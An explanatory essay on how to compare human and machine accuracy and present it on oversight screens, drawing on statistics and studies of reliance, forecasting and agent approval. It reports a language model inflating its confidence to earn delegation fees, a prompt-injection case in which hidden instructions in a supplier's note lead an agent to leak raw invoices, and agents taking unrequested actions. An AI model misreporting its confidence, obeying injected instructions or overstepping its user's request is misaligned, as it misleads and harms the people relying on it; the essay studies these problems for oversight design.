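Suppose a machine is right 85% of the time and a human 80%, and each has a record of 20 independent cases. On average, the machine makes 3 errors and the human 4. We can find how often the machine's record looks worse by multiplying the probability of each possible number of human errors by the probability that the machine makes more, then adding the products. The binomial formula gives both probabilities. For example, the chance that the human makes exactly 2 errors is 190 × 0.2² × 0.8¹⁸ = 13.7%, where 190 is the number of ways to pick 2 cases out of 20.

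| Human's errors | Chance of this | Chance the machine makes more | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 5.8% | 82.4% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 59.5% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 20.5% | 35.2% | 7.2% |
| 4 | 21.8% | 17.0% | 3.7% |
| 5 or more | 37.0% | 3.9% on average | 1.4% |

The products add up to about 26%, which is how often the machine has the worse record despite being the better performer. The two tie 15% of the time, and the machine has the better record only 58% of the time.

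To see how long a record would settle the matter, start with how much the gap between the two scores varies by luck. With *n* cases each, its standard deviation is

√[(0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20) / *n*] = √(0.2875 / *n*).

For 20 cases this is 12 percentage points, more than twice the true gap of 5. By the usual 5% standard of significance, researchers treat a gap as real if it is at least 1.96 standard deviations from zero. For the comparison to pass that test 80% of the time, the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations. Setting 0.05 = 2.80 × √(0.2875 / *n*) gives

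*n* = 2.80² × 0.2875 / 0.05² ≈ 900 cases each.

A driver who makes ten trips a week and alternates between her own routes and the app's would need about three and a half years.

Testing the human and the machine on the same cases can reduce the number needed to tell which is more accurate. If both are wrong on the same 10% of cases, the machine alone on another 5% and the human alone on another 10%, about 470 shared cases are enough, because the cases that both get wrong no longer add noise to the comparison. Larger gaps also take far fewer cases to detect, with only about 30 each needed to tell 90% accuracy from 60%.

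Someone who must choose after 20 cases, with nothing else to go on, should still pick the higher scorer. If the true gap is 5 percentage points, the wrong choice leads to only 5 extra errors per 100 cases. A short record is much more dangerous when the errors that matter are rare and serious. A machine that fails disastrously on 14% of cases still has about a 5% chance of getting through 20 without a disaster. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with the same confidence would take about 300 cases without a disaster.

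All these figures assume independent cases. Twenty trips during the same week of roadworks are worth far fewer than twenty.

### When people get the harder cases

A long record can mislead too, if the human and the machine did different work. Suppose a hospital gives most of its easy scans to a program and most of its hard ones to radiologists.

| | Program: correct | Radiologists: correct |
|---|---|---|
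| Easy scans | 768 of 800 (96%) | 188 of 200 (94%) |
| Hard scans | 120 of 200 (60%) | 600 of 800 (75%) |
| All scans | 888 of 1,000 (88.8%) | 788 of 1,000 (78.8%) |

The program leads the radiologists by 10 points overall but trails them by 15 on hard scans. Its overall lead comes from how the hospital divided the scans. Half of the 2,000 scans were hard, and if the program and the radiologists had each read that mix, the program would have scored 78% and the radiologists 84.5%.

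The share of hard scans, *s*, determines which is better overall. The program's expected score is 96 − 36*s* and the radiologists' is 94 − 19*s*, so they are equal when *s* = 2/17, or about 12%. If each has to choose one reader for all its scans, a screening clinic with few hard scans should therefore prefer the program and a referral hospital should prefer the radiologists, even if both see the same accurate table.

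Separate scores for easy and hard scans allow a fair comparison of radiologists and a program only if the hospital recorded what made a scan hard. If a nurse sent some scans to a radiologist because the patient looked ill, and nobody recorded that, the radiologists' "easy" scans may have been harder than the program's. Giving both the same scans, or assigning scans at random, avoids this.

The cases used to compare doctors with an AI system may not resemble the next patient. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison by Microsoft AI researchers using 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes difficult diagnoses as teaching material. Each case began with a summary of two or three sentences. The doctor or AI system then asked questions and ordered tests before naming a disease. The AI system was right 80%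 of the time and the doctors 20%.

The gap is too wide to be luck, and the researchers used consecutive cases, so they didn't pick ones that suited their system. But the journal had already chosen the cases for being unusual or instructive. The physicians were generalists with a median of 12 years' experience, and many patients like these would end up seeing a specialist. The result is good evidence that the system can help with a puzzling illness. It is weak evidence of how the system would handle an ordinary sore throat, or how often it would find a disease in someone who is well, since healthy people rarely appear in such cases.

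### Who the humans were and how they worked

Human scores also depend heavily on test conditions. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests in which AI systems answer questions about images. Of these, 52 reported no human result, and another 28 reported one but not how many people it came from. Only one paper mentioned a time limit.

The researchers then tested people on 960 questions from ten of these tests, reducing each question to two possible answers. They varied how long people saw the image and whether people read the question before seeing it.

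| Time with the image | Question first shown | Accuracy of online participants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 seconds | after the image | 66.9% |
| 0.08 seconds | before the image | 68.7% |
| as long as they liked | after the image | 75.8% |
| as long as they liked | before the image | 81.0% |

Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the people in the first row, but only 6 beat the people in the last. This contrast is extreme, because few designers would use a glimpse of 0.08 seconds as their human baseline. But even among people who could look for as long as they liked, reading the question first raised scores by 5 points, which is as large as the gap that took 900 cases to detect in the example above.

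Kang and colleagues could not come close to reproducing some published scores. On a test of small details in large images, the published human accuracy was 98.95%, while their own participants managed 60.6% at best. The comparison is rough because the two used different answer formats and sets of questions. Kang and colleagues also showed images at a fixed size, and they suspect that some of the details were too small to see. If so, people who could zoom in would have done much better, and part of a model's lead on those questions would come from the fixed image size.

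Researchers also have to decide whose results count. For ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games for testing AI systems, the organisers had ten members of the public try each game. According to *VISTA* (2026), the baseline for each level is the median number of moves among those who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number did. If four people finish a level in 20, 30, 40 and 50 moves and six give up, the baseline is 40 moves. A machine that finishes in 60 moves falls short of the baseline but does better than most of the people who tried.

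*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) uses a more demanding reference. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the "human" score was the 80th percentile of their results on that problem. This composite can score far higher than any of the individuals. If everyone had a 40% chance of solving each problem, and scores were pass or fail, the composite would solve about 95%, because it passes whenever at least 5 of the 20 people do. The paper justifies this choice on the grounds that many online workers make little effort, which is a fair concern if the aim is to learn what attentive people can do. But someone deciding whether to give the next problem to a colleague needs to know how often one person succeeds.

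Even "human alone" can mean different things. Xu and colleagues let participants in their human baseline search the internet and use AI tools, provided they didn't rely on AI alone. Participants took about three minutes per question on average and earned £15 an hour. This is a sensible baseline for someone with ordinary tools and limited time, but not for an unaided person or an expert with several hours available.

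The human baseline should match the person who would otherwise do the work, with the time, tools and incentives that person would have, so the right conditions depend on the purpose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Developers who follow it state how they recruited the human participants, how they got them to perform well, how the participants scored, and how their test differed from the AI's. Readers need these details to judge whether the baseline fits.

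### Updates that change which cases go wrong

A machine's average accuracy can improve while it gets worse at the cases where its users have learned to trust it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned that a 95% accurate system is reliable for elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a 98% accurate version whose errors are on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps accepting its advice about them.

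To test the effect, the researchers had online workers look for defective objects with the help of an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. Workers could instead get a guaranteed correct answer that earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer also earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). But Marvin's errors followed a rule, such as being wrong whenever the object was a blue square. A worker who learned the rule could earn an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object by accepting Marvin's answer only when it was right.

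After 75 of the 150 objects, some workers got an updated version of Marvin that was right 85% of the time. They earned more than workers who kept the old version if the update only removed errors, but less if it also introduced new errors, even though the updated version was more accurate.

The payoffs explain how this can happen. In the worst case, all of the updated Marvin's errors fall on objects the worker has learned to accept. A worker who hasn't noticed the change earns only 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object. If the update had only removed errors, the same worker would still earn 3.2 cents.

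Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves past successes with

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right.

In one study, researchers trained two kinds of model to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Every retrained model discriminated better between outcomes than the one it replaced, but its compatibility with the old model was only between 0.40 and 0.76. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a larger change than most updates, so these scores may overstate the disruption a typical update causes.

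Developers can reduce the disruption by adding a penalty for new errors during training. In these tests, a moderate penalty made updates noticeably more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but a strong penalty reduced accuracy more. Users also see different cases. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) adapted the penalty to individual users, which improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users.

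McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to say which version of a model they tested, whether they released that version, and, if not, how the tested and released versions differ in ability. This information helps readers judge whether the test results apply to the version in use.

### A lead that nearly disappeared

In forecasting, a clear human lead almost vanished in little over a year. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots and ten professional forecasters estimate the chances of the same future events. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. To compare the groups, Metaculus combines the ten professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and does the same for ten of the best bots. The table shows the professionals' average lead, in points per question, for each tournament with such a comparison, based on figures in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson,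 2026).

| Tournament | Professionals' lead |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The average of the first four results described them well but was a very bad forecast of the next tournament. Anyone who looked at those results in mid-2025 could reasonably have concluded that the professionals were well ahead and that the bots weren't catching up.

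The latest lead is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935), but that doesn't prove the two teams are equal. On the 99 questions they shared in spring 2026, the 95% confidence interval ran from a lead of 4.87 points for the professionals to a lead of 2.37 for the bots. The professionals scored better on 64% of those questions, but the averages were close because many of the bots' wins were larger. The professionals would therefore have appeared well ahead on a screen that counted wins, but nearly level with the bots on one that showed average scores.

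The result also depends on which bots someone can use. In summer 2026, a combined forecast from all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. The top four individual forecasters were all professionals, although bots took four of the top ten places, up from one in the spring. The 0.26 therefore does not mean that a randomly picked bot and one of these professionals are equally good choices.

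Human baselines can also go out of date. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared current models with superforecasters, people chosen for their outstanding forecasting records. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done against newer models. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* called this a fundamental flaw and praised Metaculus for keeping its human results fresh. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts. *Not So Fast* also relied on evidence that was less current than it seemed. It cited reports that Metaculus's professionals had always led "by a large margin", but in that spring's tournament they had led by 1.25 points.

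### When the supplier has something to gain

Developers can make a machine look better by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a company has ten versions of a program, each correct 85% of the time, and tests every version on 20 cases. The best of the ten will score about 96% on average. If the company publishes only that score, the result is real, but users should still expect 85% accuracy. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that companies have tested several variants to do well on a particular benchmark, and have compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. Metaculus avoids inflating its bot team's score in this way by choosing the team based on questions that don't count in the comparison with the professionals.

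An accuracy figure is also less reliable for buyers when more bad products carry the same one. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, gave 330 people 30 decisions about skin lesions, loan applications and hotel reviews. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were designed to be right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

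Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy label. The good systems were labelled about 90% accurate, and so were a third of the bad ones, which represented systems that do well in tests but fail in use because of poor training data. The other bad systems were labelled about 65% accurate. Participants earned 30 coins for each correct decision. In the table, the first four columns follow from the design, and the last shows what participants gained.

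| Bad systems among the ten | Good systems among those labelled 90% | Accuracy if picked at random | Accuracy if picked by the 90% label | Coins gained from labels, per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 68% | 81% | 36 |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 45% | 65% | 24 |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 23% | 34% | 8 (could be chance) |

The same label was nearly accurate in the first market and badly wrong in the third. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, so people in the third market would have done better to ignore the systems. The labels helped people who delegated pick better systems but didn't change how often people delegated.

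Another 30 people, all in the market with nine bad systems, also saw a rating of each system's data quality, which identified the good one with certainty. They earned about 91 coins more per ten decisions than people who saw only names. But they delegated only 58% of their decisions, which cost them an average of 147 coins, or about 50 cents, over the whole experiment. Because the researchers tried full disclosure in only one market, we can't tell how much it would add where most systems are good. The experiment probably also exaggerates the value of labels, since few real products do much worse than a coin toss on questions with two answers.

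AI agents can also report how confident they are in each new task. Such reports could be more useful than an average of past performance, but only if they are honest. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates to it, whether or not it succeeds. The user doesn't know how honest or able the agent is, and she sees how it performs only if she delegates.

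In a two-round model, a fee-seeking agent never reports honestly in equilibrium when its reports affect its earnings. If the user believed every confident report was honest, she would blame a failure on bad luck. The agent could then claim high confidence in a task it expected to fail, collect the fee and keep its reputation. How often it bluffs depends on how much it values the current fee over later ones, and on whether its reputation could survive a failure.

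The researchers then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it was likely to complete and on 56% of those it would probably fail. To see what this does to a report, suppose half of all tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have a 30% chance. From an honest agent, "high confidence" means a 90% chance. From this one, it means

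(0.98 × 0.90 + 0.56 × 0.30) / (0.98 + 0.56) ≈ 68%.

The distortion also appeared on real maths questions, where the model had to judge its own chances of being right. When simply asked for its confidence, the model gave an average of 82%, but its accuracy was 73%. Once fees depended on delegation, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 points to 19. Among answers it gave with at least 90% confidence, the share that were correct fell from 87% to 74%.

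Arghal and colleagues estimate that under the first pattern of reports, a trusting user would lose 68% of what she could gain from an honest agent. If she knew exactly how the agent distorted its reports, she could recover less than a third of that loss, because she can't tell easy tasks from hard ones when the agent gives the same report for both. The study modeled the user as a mathematical rule, so it doesn't show how quickly a real person would grow suspicious.

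## How should an oversight screen present human and machine performance?

A screen can lead people to use a machine more without improving their decisions. If the machine is worse than its user, or wrong in the cases where the user follows it, using it more leads to more mistakes. A designer therefore has to judge a screen by the decisions people make with it. It also helps to know why those decisions fall short, because changing how much people trust the machine fixes only some of the problems.

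### Following the machine too much, or on the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people's decisions with those of an ideal user who has the same information and makes the best possible use of it. For each case she has two answers, the person's own and the machine's, and picks one. Her results provide two reference points:

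- The baseline is what she gets by always picking the person or always picking the machine, whichever does better overall.
- The benchmark is what she gets by looking at each case and picking the answer that is likelier to be right.

Real people can fall short of the benchmark by following the machine too often or too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, or by following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. To separate the two, the researchers calculate how well the ideal user would do if she had to follow the machine exactly as often as the real people did but could choose in which cases to follow it.

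Suppose the driver and her app disagree about 100 trips, and on each trip one of them has the better route. She has it on 70% of the 40 trips in her own district, and the app has it on 80% of the 60 trips elsewhere. If she always follows the app, she takes the better route on 12 + 48 = 60 trips, which is the baseline. If she uses her own routes in her district and the app's elsewhere, she takes the better route on 28 + 48 = 76 trips, which is the benchmark. The table gives invented results for three screens.

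| Screen | Local trips on which she follows the app | Other trips on which she follows it | Better route chosen | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The app's overall accuracy | 30 of 40 | 50 of 60 | 58 | 8 | 10 |
| The same, with a warning that the app makes mistakes | 20 of 40 | 40 of 60 | 56 | 0 | 20 |
| Separate scores for local and other trips | 10 of 40 | 50 of 60 | 66 | 0 | 10 |

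With the first screen, she follows the app on 80 trips. The ideal user, if she had to follow it 80 times, would do so on all 60 trips elsewhere and only 20 local ones, and would get the better route on 68. The reliance loss is therefore 76 − 68 = 8 trips, and the discrimination loss is 68 − 58 = 10. (Guo and colleagues divide both by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, here 16 trips, so that they can compare different experiments.)

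The warning reduces her reliance on the app to exactly the right level, 60 trips, but her choices get slightly worse. She now ignores the app on more local trips, which helps, but also on more of the trips where she needs it. The separate scores are the only display that helps her make more than the 60 good choices she would have made by following the app every time.

Something similar seems to have happened in a real experiment from 2021, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI more often than the ideal user would have, but that this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions,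 so a screen that only lowered their trust would have addressed the smaller problem.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed the hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan. The machine was so much better than the workers that even the ideal user gained almost nothing by adding the workers' answers to the machine's, so no screen could have made the combination much better than the machine alone. Workers who saw the machine's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw highlighted words. It isn't obvious why, since the accuracy figure was the same for every review and couldn't show which of the machine's answers were wrong.

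The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. Guo and colleagues' main calculation treats the outcomes in the data as if the ideal user could have learned them in advance, so some of the loss it measures may be bad luck. They report the same conclusions from a more cautious method that groups similar cases. To score its own screens this way, an organisation would have to record people's first answers as well as their final ones, and find out the outcomes of cases it would not normally follow up.

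### Showing who is likelier to be right

If most of the loss comes from following the machine on the wrong cases, one remedy is to tell people, for each case, whether they or the machine is more likely to be right. Many machines can estimate their own chance of being correct. Estimating a person's chance is harder, and asking people how confident they are may not help. A small pilot study in *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) found no clear relation between people's confidence in their answers and their accuracy.

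Ma and colleagues therefore estimated it from people's earlier decisions. The task was to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on age, education, occupation, marital status and working hours.

1. The person judges 20 cases alone.
2. A program infers the rules she seems to be using, and she corrects them.
3. For each new case, the program finds the ten most similar cases with known outcomes and applies her rules to them.
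4. Her estimated chance of being right is the share that her rules get right, pulled towards 50% if the ten cases are not very similar to the new one.

How far the estimate is pulled toward 50% depends on each old case's weight, 2/(2 + *d*), where *d* measures how different that case is from the new one. If *d* is 2 for all ten old cases, each has a weight of one half. If her rules get eight of the ten right, her estimated chance of being right on the new case is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%.

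In a test with 30 people, when only the person or only the AI was right, this method picked the correct one 76% of the time. A simpler rule, which chose the AI whenever its confidence was above 70%, was right in 67% of these cases. The estimates are therefore useful, but they would still favor the wrong one in about a quarter of such cases.

The main experiment had 293 participants and an AI that was right 70% of the time. Three of the five screens used the new estimates.

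| Screen | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
| AI's answer, with both estimates displayed | 75.8% |
| Person answers first if she is likelier to be right; otherwise sees the AI's answer at once | 76.7% |
| AI's answer hidden if she is likelier to be right, leaving only its explanation | 75.4% |

With the best of the three screens, people answered just under one more question in 20 correctly than when they were shown the AI's confidence. Only that screen had a statistically clear advantage (p = 0.027, compared with 0.078 for each of the other two). The gain came mainly from people rejecting more of the AI's wrong answers. Showing the AI's confidence alone did not improve accuracy, although a similar display had helped in Chen and colleagues' experiment on diabetic meals.

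Many people who saw both estimates made little use of them. About a quarter said they ignored them, and nearly as many doubted that a program could judge their ability. A few became less sure of themselves. If the estimate is wrong, a doctor who reads that she is probably mistaken may drop a correct diagnosis. Changing the order of the answers avoids showing people a number, but Ma and colleagues point out that someone who answers first may become too sure when the AI then agrees. Hiding the AI's answer also deprived people of advice that would have been right.

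An easier option is to show separate records for different kinds of cases, as in the driver's third screen. The person then estimates whether the human or the machine is more likely to be right. The evidence for this is indirect. The ideal user needs this sort of information, and the workers in the experiment with Marvin earned more once they had learned which objects the AI got wrong. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should tell users where an AI tends to succeed or fail, rather than only how it reached its answer.

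Splitting a performance record by kind of case leaves fewer cases in each part. If a clinic divides 200 scans evenly into ten kinds, it has 20 of each, and over 20 cases a machine that is 5 points more accurate than a person will have the worse record about a quarter of the time. The screen should therefore show the number of cases beside each percentage and combine kinds that are too rare to judge. People must also be able to recognise each kind before they know the answer. A radiographer trying to find out whether a tumour is benign could not use a category such as "scans of tumours that turned out to be benign".

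### Letting people change the answer

People are much more willing to use a machine if they can adjust its answers. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to forecast high school students' percentile scores on a maths test, and told them that a statistical model's forecasts missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and not using them, 32% chose the model. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. When they could change only 10 of the 20 forecasts, but by any amount, 73% chose it.

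People chose a model more often when they could adjust it, and the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In an online experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when it was fixed, compared with 71% when they could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, 71% by up to 5 and 68% by up to 2. Those who chose an adjustable model used only about half of the adjustment available to them.

People seem to want some say in a forecast, whether it comes from a person or an algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues found that the right to adjust forecasts by 5 percentiles raised the share of people who accepted them from 21% to 41% when another person had made them, and from 46% to 69% when an algorithm had.

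Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the experiment with 280 people who forecast hourly bicycle rentals. The model was chosen by 51% of participants when they couldn't change its forecasts and by 74% when they could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles. Some participants also saw graphs of how the model used the weather and the time of day. This made little difference, as 64% chose the model with the graphs and 60% without. However, Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed well over a thousand people to detect an effect as small as the one they saw on accuracy.

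Greater acceptance improved people's results in both studies because some people would otherwise have relied on their own, much less accurate forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that people's adjustments often made the model's forecasts worse. In a third experiment, people who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged for the first ten students did better than people who could change them freely. An employer who can require staff to use a good model may therefore lose accuracy by letting them edit its answers.

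Tightly limiting how far people can adjust a forecast may protect a good forecast from bad edits, but the evidence is mixed. In the second half of that third experiment, people who chose to adjust within 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, while those who chose to adjust freely missed by 20.3. Bohlen and colleagues found no such benefit: their participants missed by 110 bicycles on average when the limit was 50 and by 100 when there was no limit, a difference that could be due to chance.

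A limit on adjustments also has a more basic problem for oversight, because it stops people from fully correcting large errors. If a typing error leads the model to forecast the 80th percentile for a student who belongs at the 20th, someone who may move the forecast by only 10 points can lower it only to the 70th. Overseers are there partly to catch such errors, so they need a way to reject an answer outright, even if the screen discourages small edits.

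It is doubtful that people would make good use of an option to change an algorithm's forecasts. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) told 292 participants that an algorithm and another person were equally accurate, then had them choose whose forecasts to use. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time when the forecasts were final and 7 percentage points more often when they could change them. Their changes reduced accuracy on average. They were also less likely to change the forecasts with the largest errors, and made smaller changes when they did.

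This apparently serious failure of oversight may reflect the task. When a forecast of a test score is far off, it is usually because the student is unusual, such as one who does badly despite having ambitious plans and well-prepared friends. An overseer looking at the same facts would also expect a high score and see no reason to intervene. The result shows that people can't correct errors they have no information about, but they might still catch a plainly absurd forecast.

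### Approving what an agent does

The person overseeing an AI agent usually has to judge an action the agent asks to take, such as sending a file, making a payment or deleting a message. The screen has to help her see whether the action goes beyond what she wanted. Three studies from the second half of 2026 looked at such decisions.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

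The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens, two of which contained the same facts. One of these two listed the agent's earlier steps in chronological order. The other put the user's original instruction at the top and showed what the action would do given those steps, such as sending the auditor a file built from raw invoices. It did not indicate whether the action broke the instruction.

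| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

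Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Rearranging the facts was associated with a further drop in unsafe approvals, estimated at 7.9 points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. With 20 people per screen, the study can't establish that the arrangement helped. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

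Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, which is far more than most users would meet. If 100 out of 10,000 requests were unsafe and the percentages in the table held, the rearranged screen would prevent about 8 more unsafe actions than the log, but it would also lead people to refuse about 165 more legitimate requests. It would be worth using only if an unsafe action did at least about 20 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. That may well be true of leaked invoices, but it probably isn't true of a misfiled email. Hossain and colleagues warn that people might also stop reading carefully when nearly every request is safe.

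A person who relies on a stated consequence must also trust that it is correct. The stated consequences in the study always were, but when the researchers tested the monitoring program that would have to work them out in practice, it caught 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. They argue that a screen should show where evidence is missing and link every statement to the recorded events behind it. Their program uses its own record of what the agent did and never the agent's account, which avoids one likely cause of the missed errors in the log study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

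Frequent requests for approval are tiring, so some systems let users set permissions in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. In the second, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group first wrote a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

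| | Approve every action | AI model decides which to refer | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved, when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of requests to the user | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Most of their rules (114 of 140) were "ask", which postponed the decision, and they usually agreed when the agent asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, users had approved 133 when prompted.

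The 66.8% excludes people who had chosen "never", because they were not asked, and this could inflate the figure. But if we count every unrequested action, including those that the rules blocked or allowed automatically, 60% still went through in this group, compared with 40% among people who approved each action. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan found that participants felt equally in control with all three designs, so asking users how safe they felt would not have revealed the problem.

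Two features of the study call for caution. The comparison was not fully random, because late in recruitment Yan assigned new participants only to the group that wrote rules. People also sometimes welcome actions they did not request. All 31 rule-writers whom the agent asked about phoning the airport to confirm a flight agreed, as did 88% of the group asked to approve each action. The gap between the groups was more worrying for reading private messages, which 74% of the rule-writers approved when asked, compared with 35% of the other group.

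People may also delegate more over time. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 students and others at an Italian technical university checked an AI's answers to questions about seven short videos. After each one, participants rated their trust and said how they would use the AI for a similar task. They chose to use it and verify its work 59% of the time, to do without it 29% of the time and to delegate fully 12% of the time.

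With each successive task, the odds of choosing a higher level of delegation rose by about 22%, so they more than tripled between the first task and the seventh. Trust did not show a similar trend. However, people were only saying what they intended to do, with no consequences, and Chiatti and colleagues can't tell whether they had learned something, become comfortable or just got tired. The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 45% per task.

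None of the three studies showed participants a track record of how often the agent had stayed within its instructions, or of how often they themselves had approved something unsafe. Chiatti and colleagues propose showing an assistant's past performance in a future experiment. We therefore don't know whether a line such as "97% of this agent's actions were within instructions" would help people oversee the agent.

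Such a figure, like the performance chart in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, would not show which requests were unsafe. Separate figures for payments, messages and deletions might be more useful. The reviewer's own record on test requests that the organisation plants among the real ones might also be more useful, because a reviewer who learns that she approved 4 of 12 unsafe requests has a reason to read the next one more carefully.

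### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Three of its articles bear on what overseers learn about performance:

- Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that state the system's level of accuracy, how the provider measured it and any known circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for the particular groups of people on whom an organisation will use the system.
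- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answers.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions.

The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, and these articles don't require the accuracy figure to appear on the overseer's screen. They also don't require a human baseline or a list of past errors. A provider could comply with Article 13 by stating that a system is 90% accurate, and the overseer still wouldn't know whether she would do better. The requirement to cover particular groups comes closest to providing the separate records that would help her choose between her own judgment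 and the machine's.

The requirement on automation bias addresses a real problem. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which incorrect advice from a supposed AI system affected people's judgments of defendants. But knowing about this tendency may not be enough to resist it. The second screen in the driver's example shows how a general warning can reduce reliance without improving decisions. Asking people to answer first, as in the best of the screens tested by Ma and colleagues, instead makes them form their own view.

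As passed, the Act would have applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Anyone planning a system should check the amended text for the date that applies to it.

### Should designers hide individual mistakes?

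Seeing a good machine make mistakes can put people off using it, as Massey and Simmons, two of the researchers behind the original aversion studies, describe in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*. Their remedy was to let people adjust the algorithm, but a designer might also use the finding to justify keeping the mistakes off the screen.

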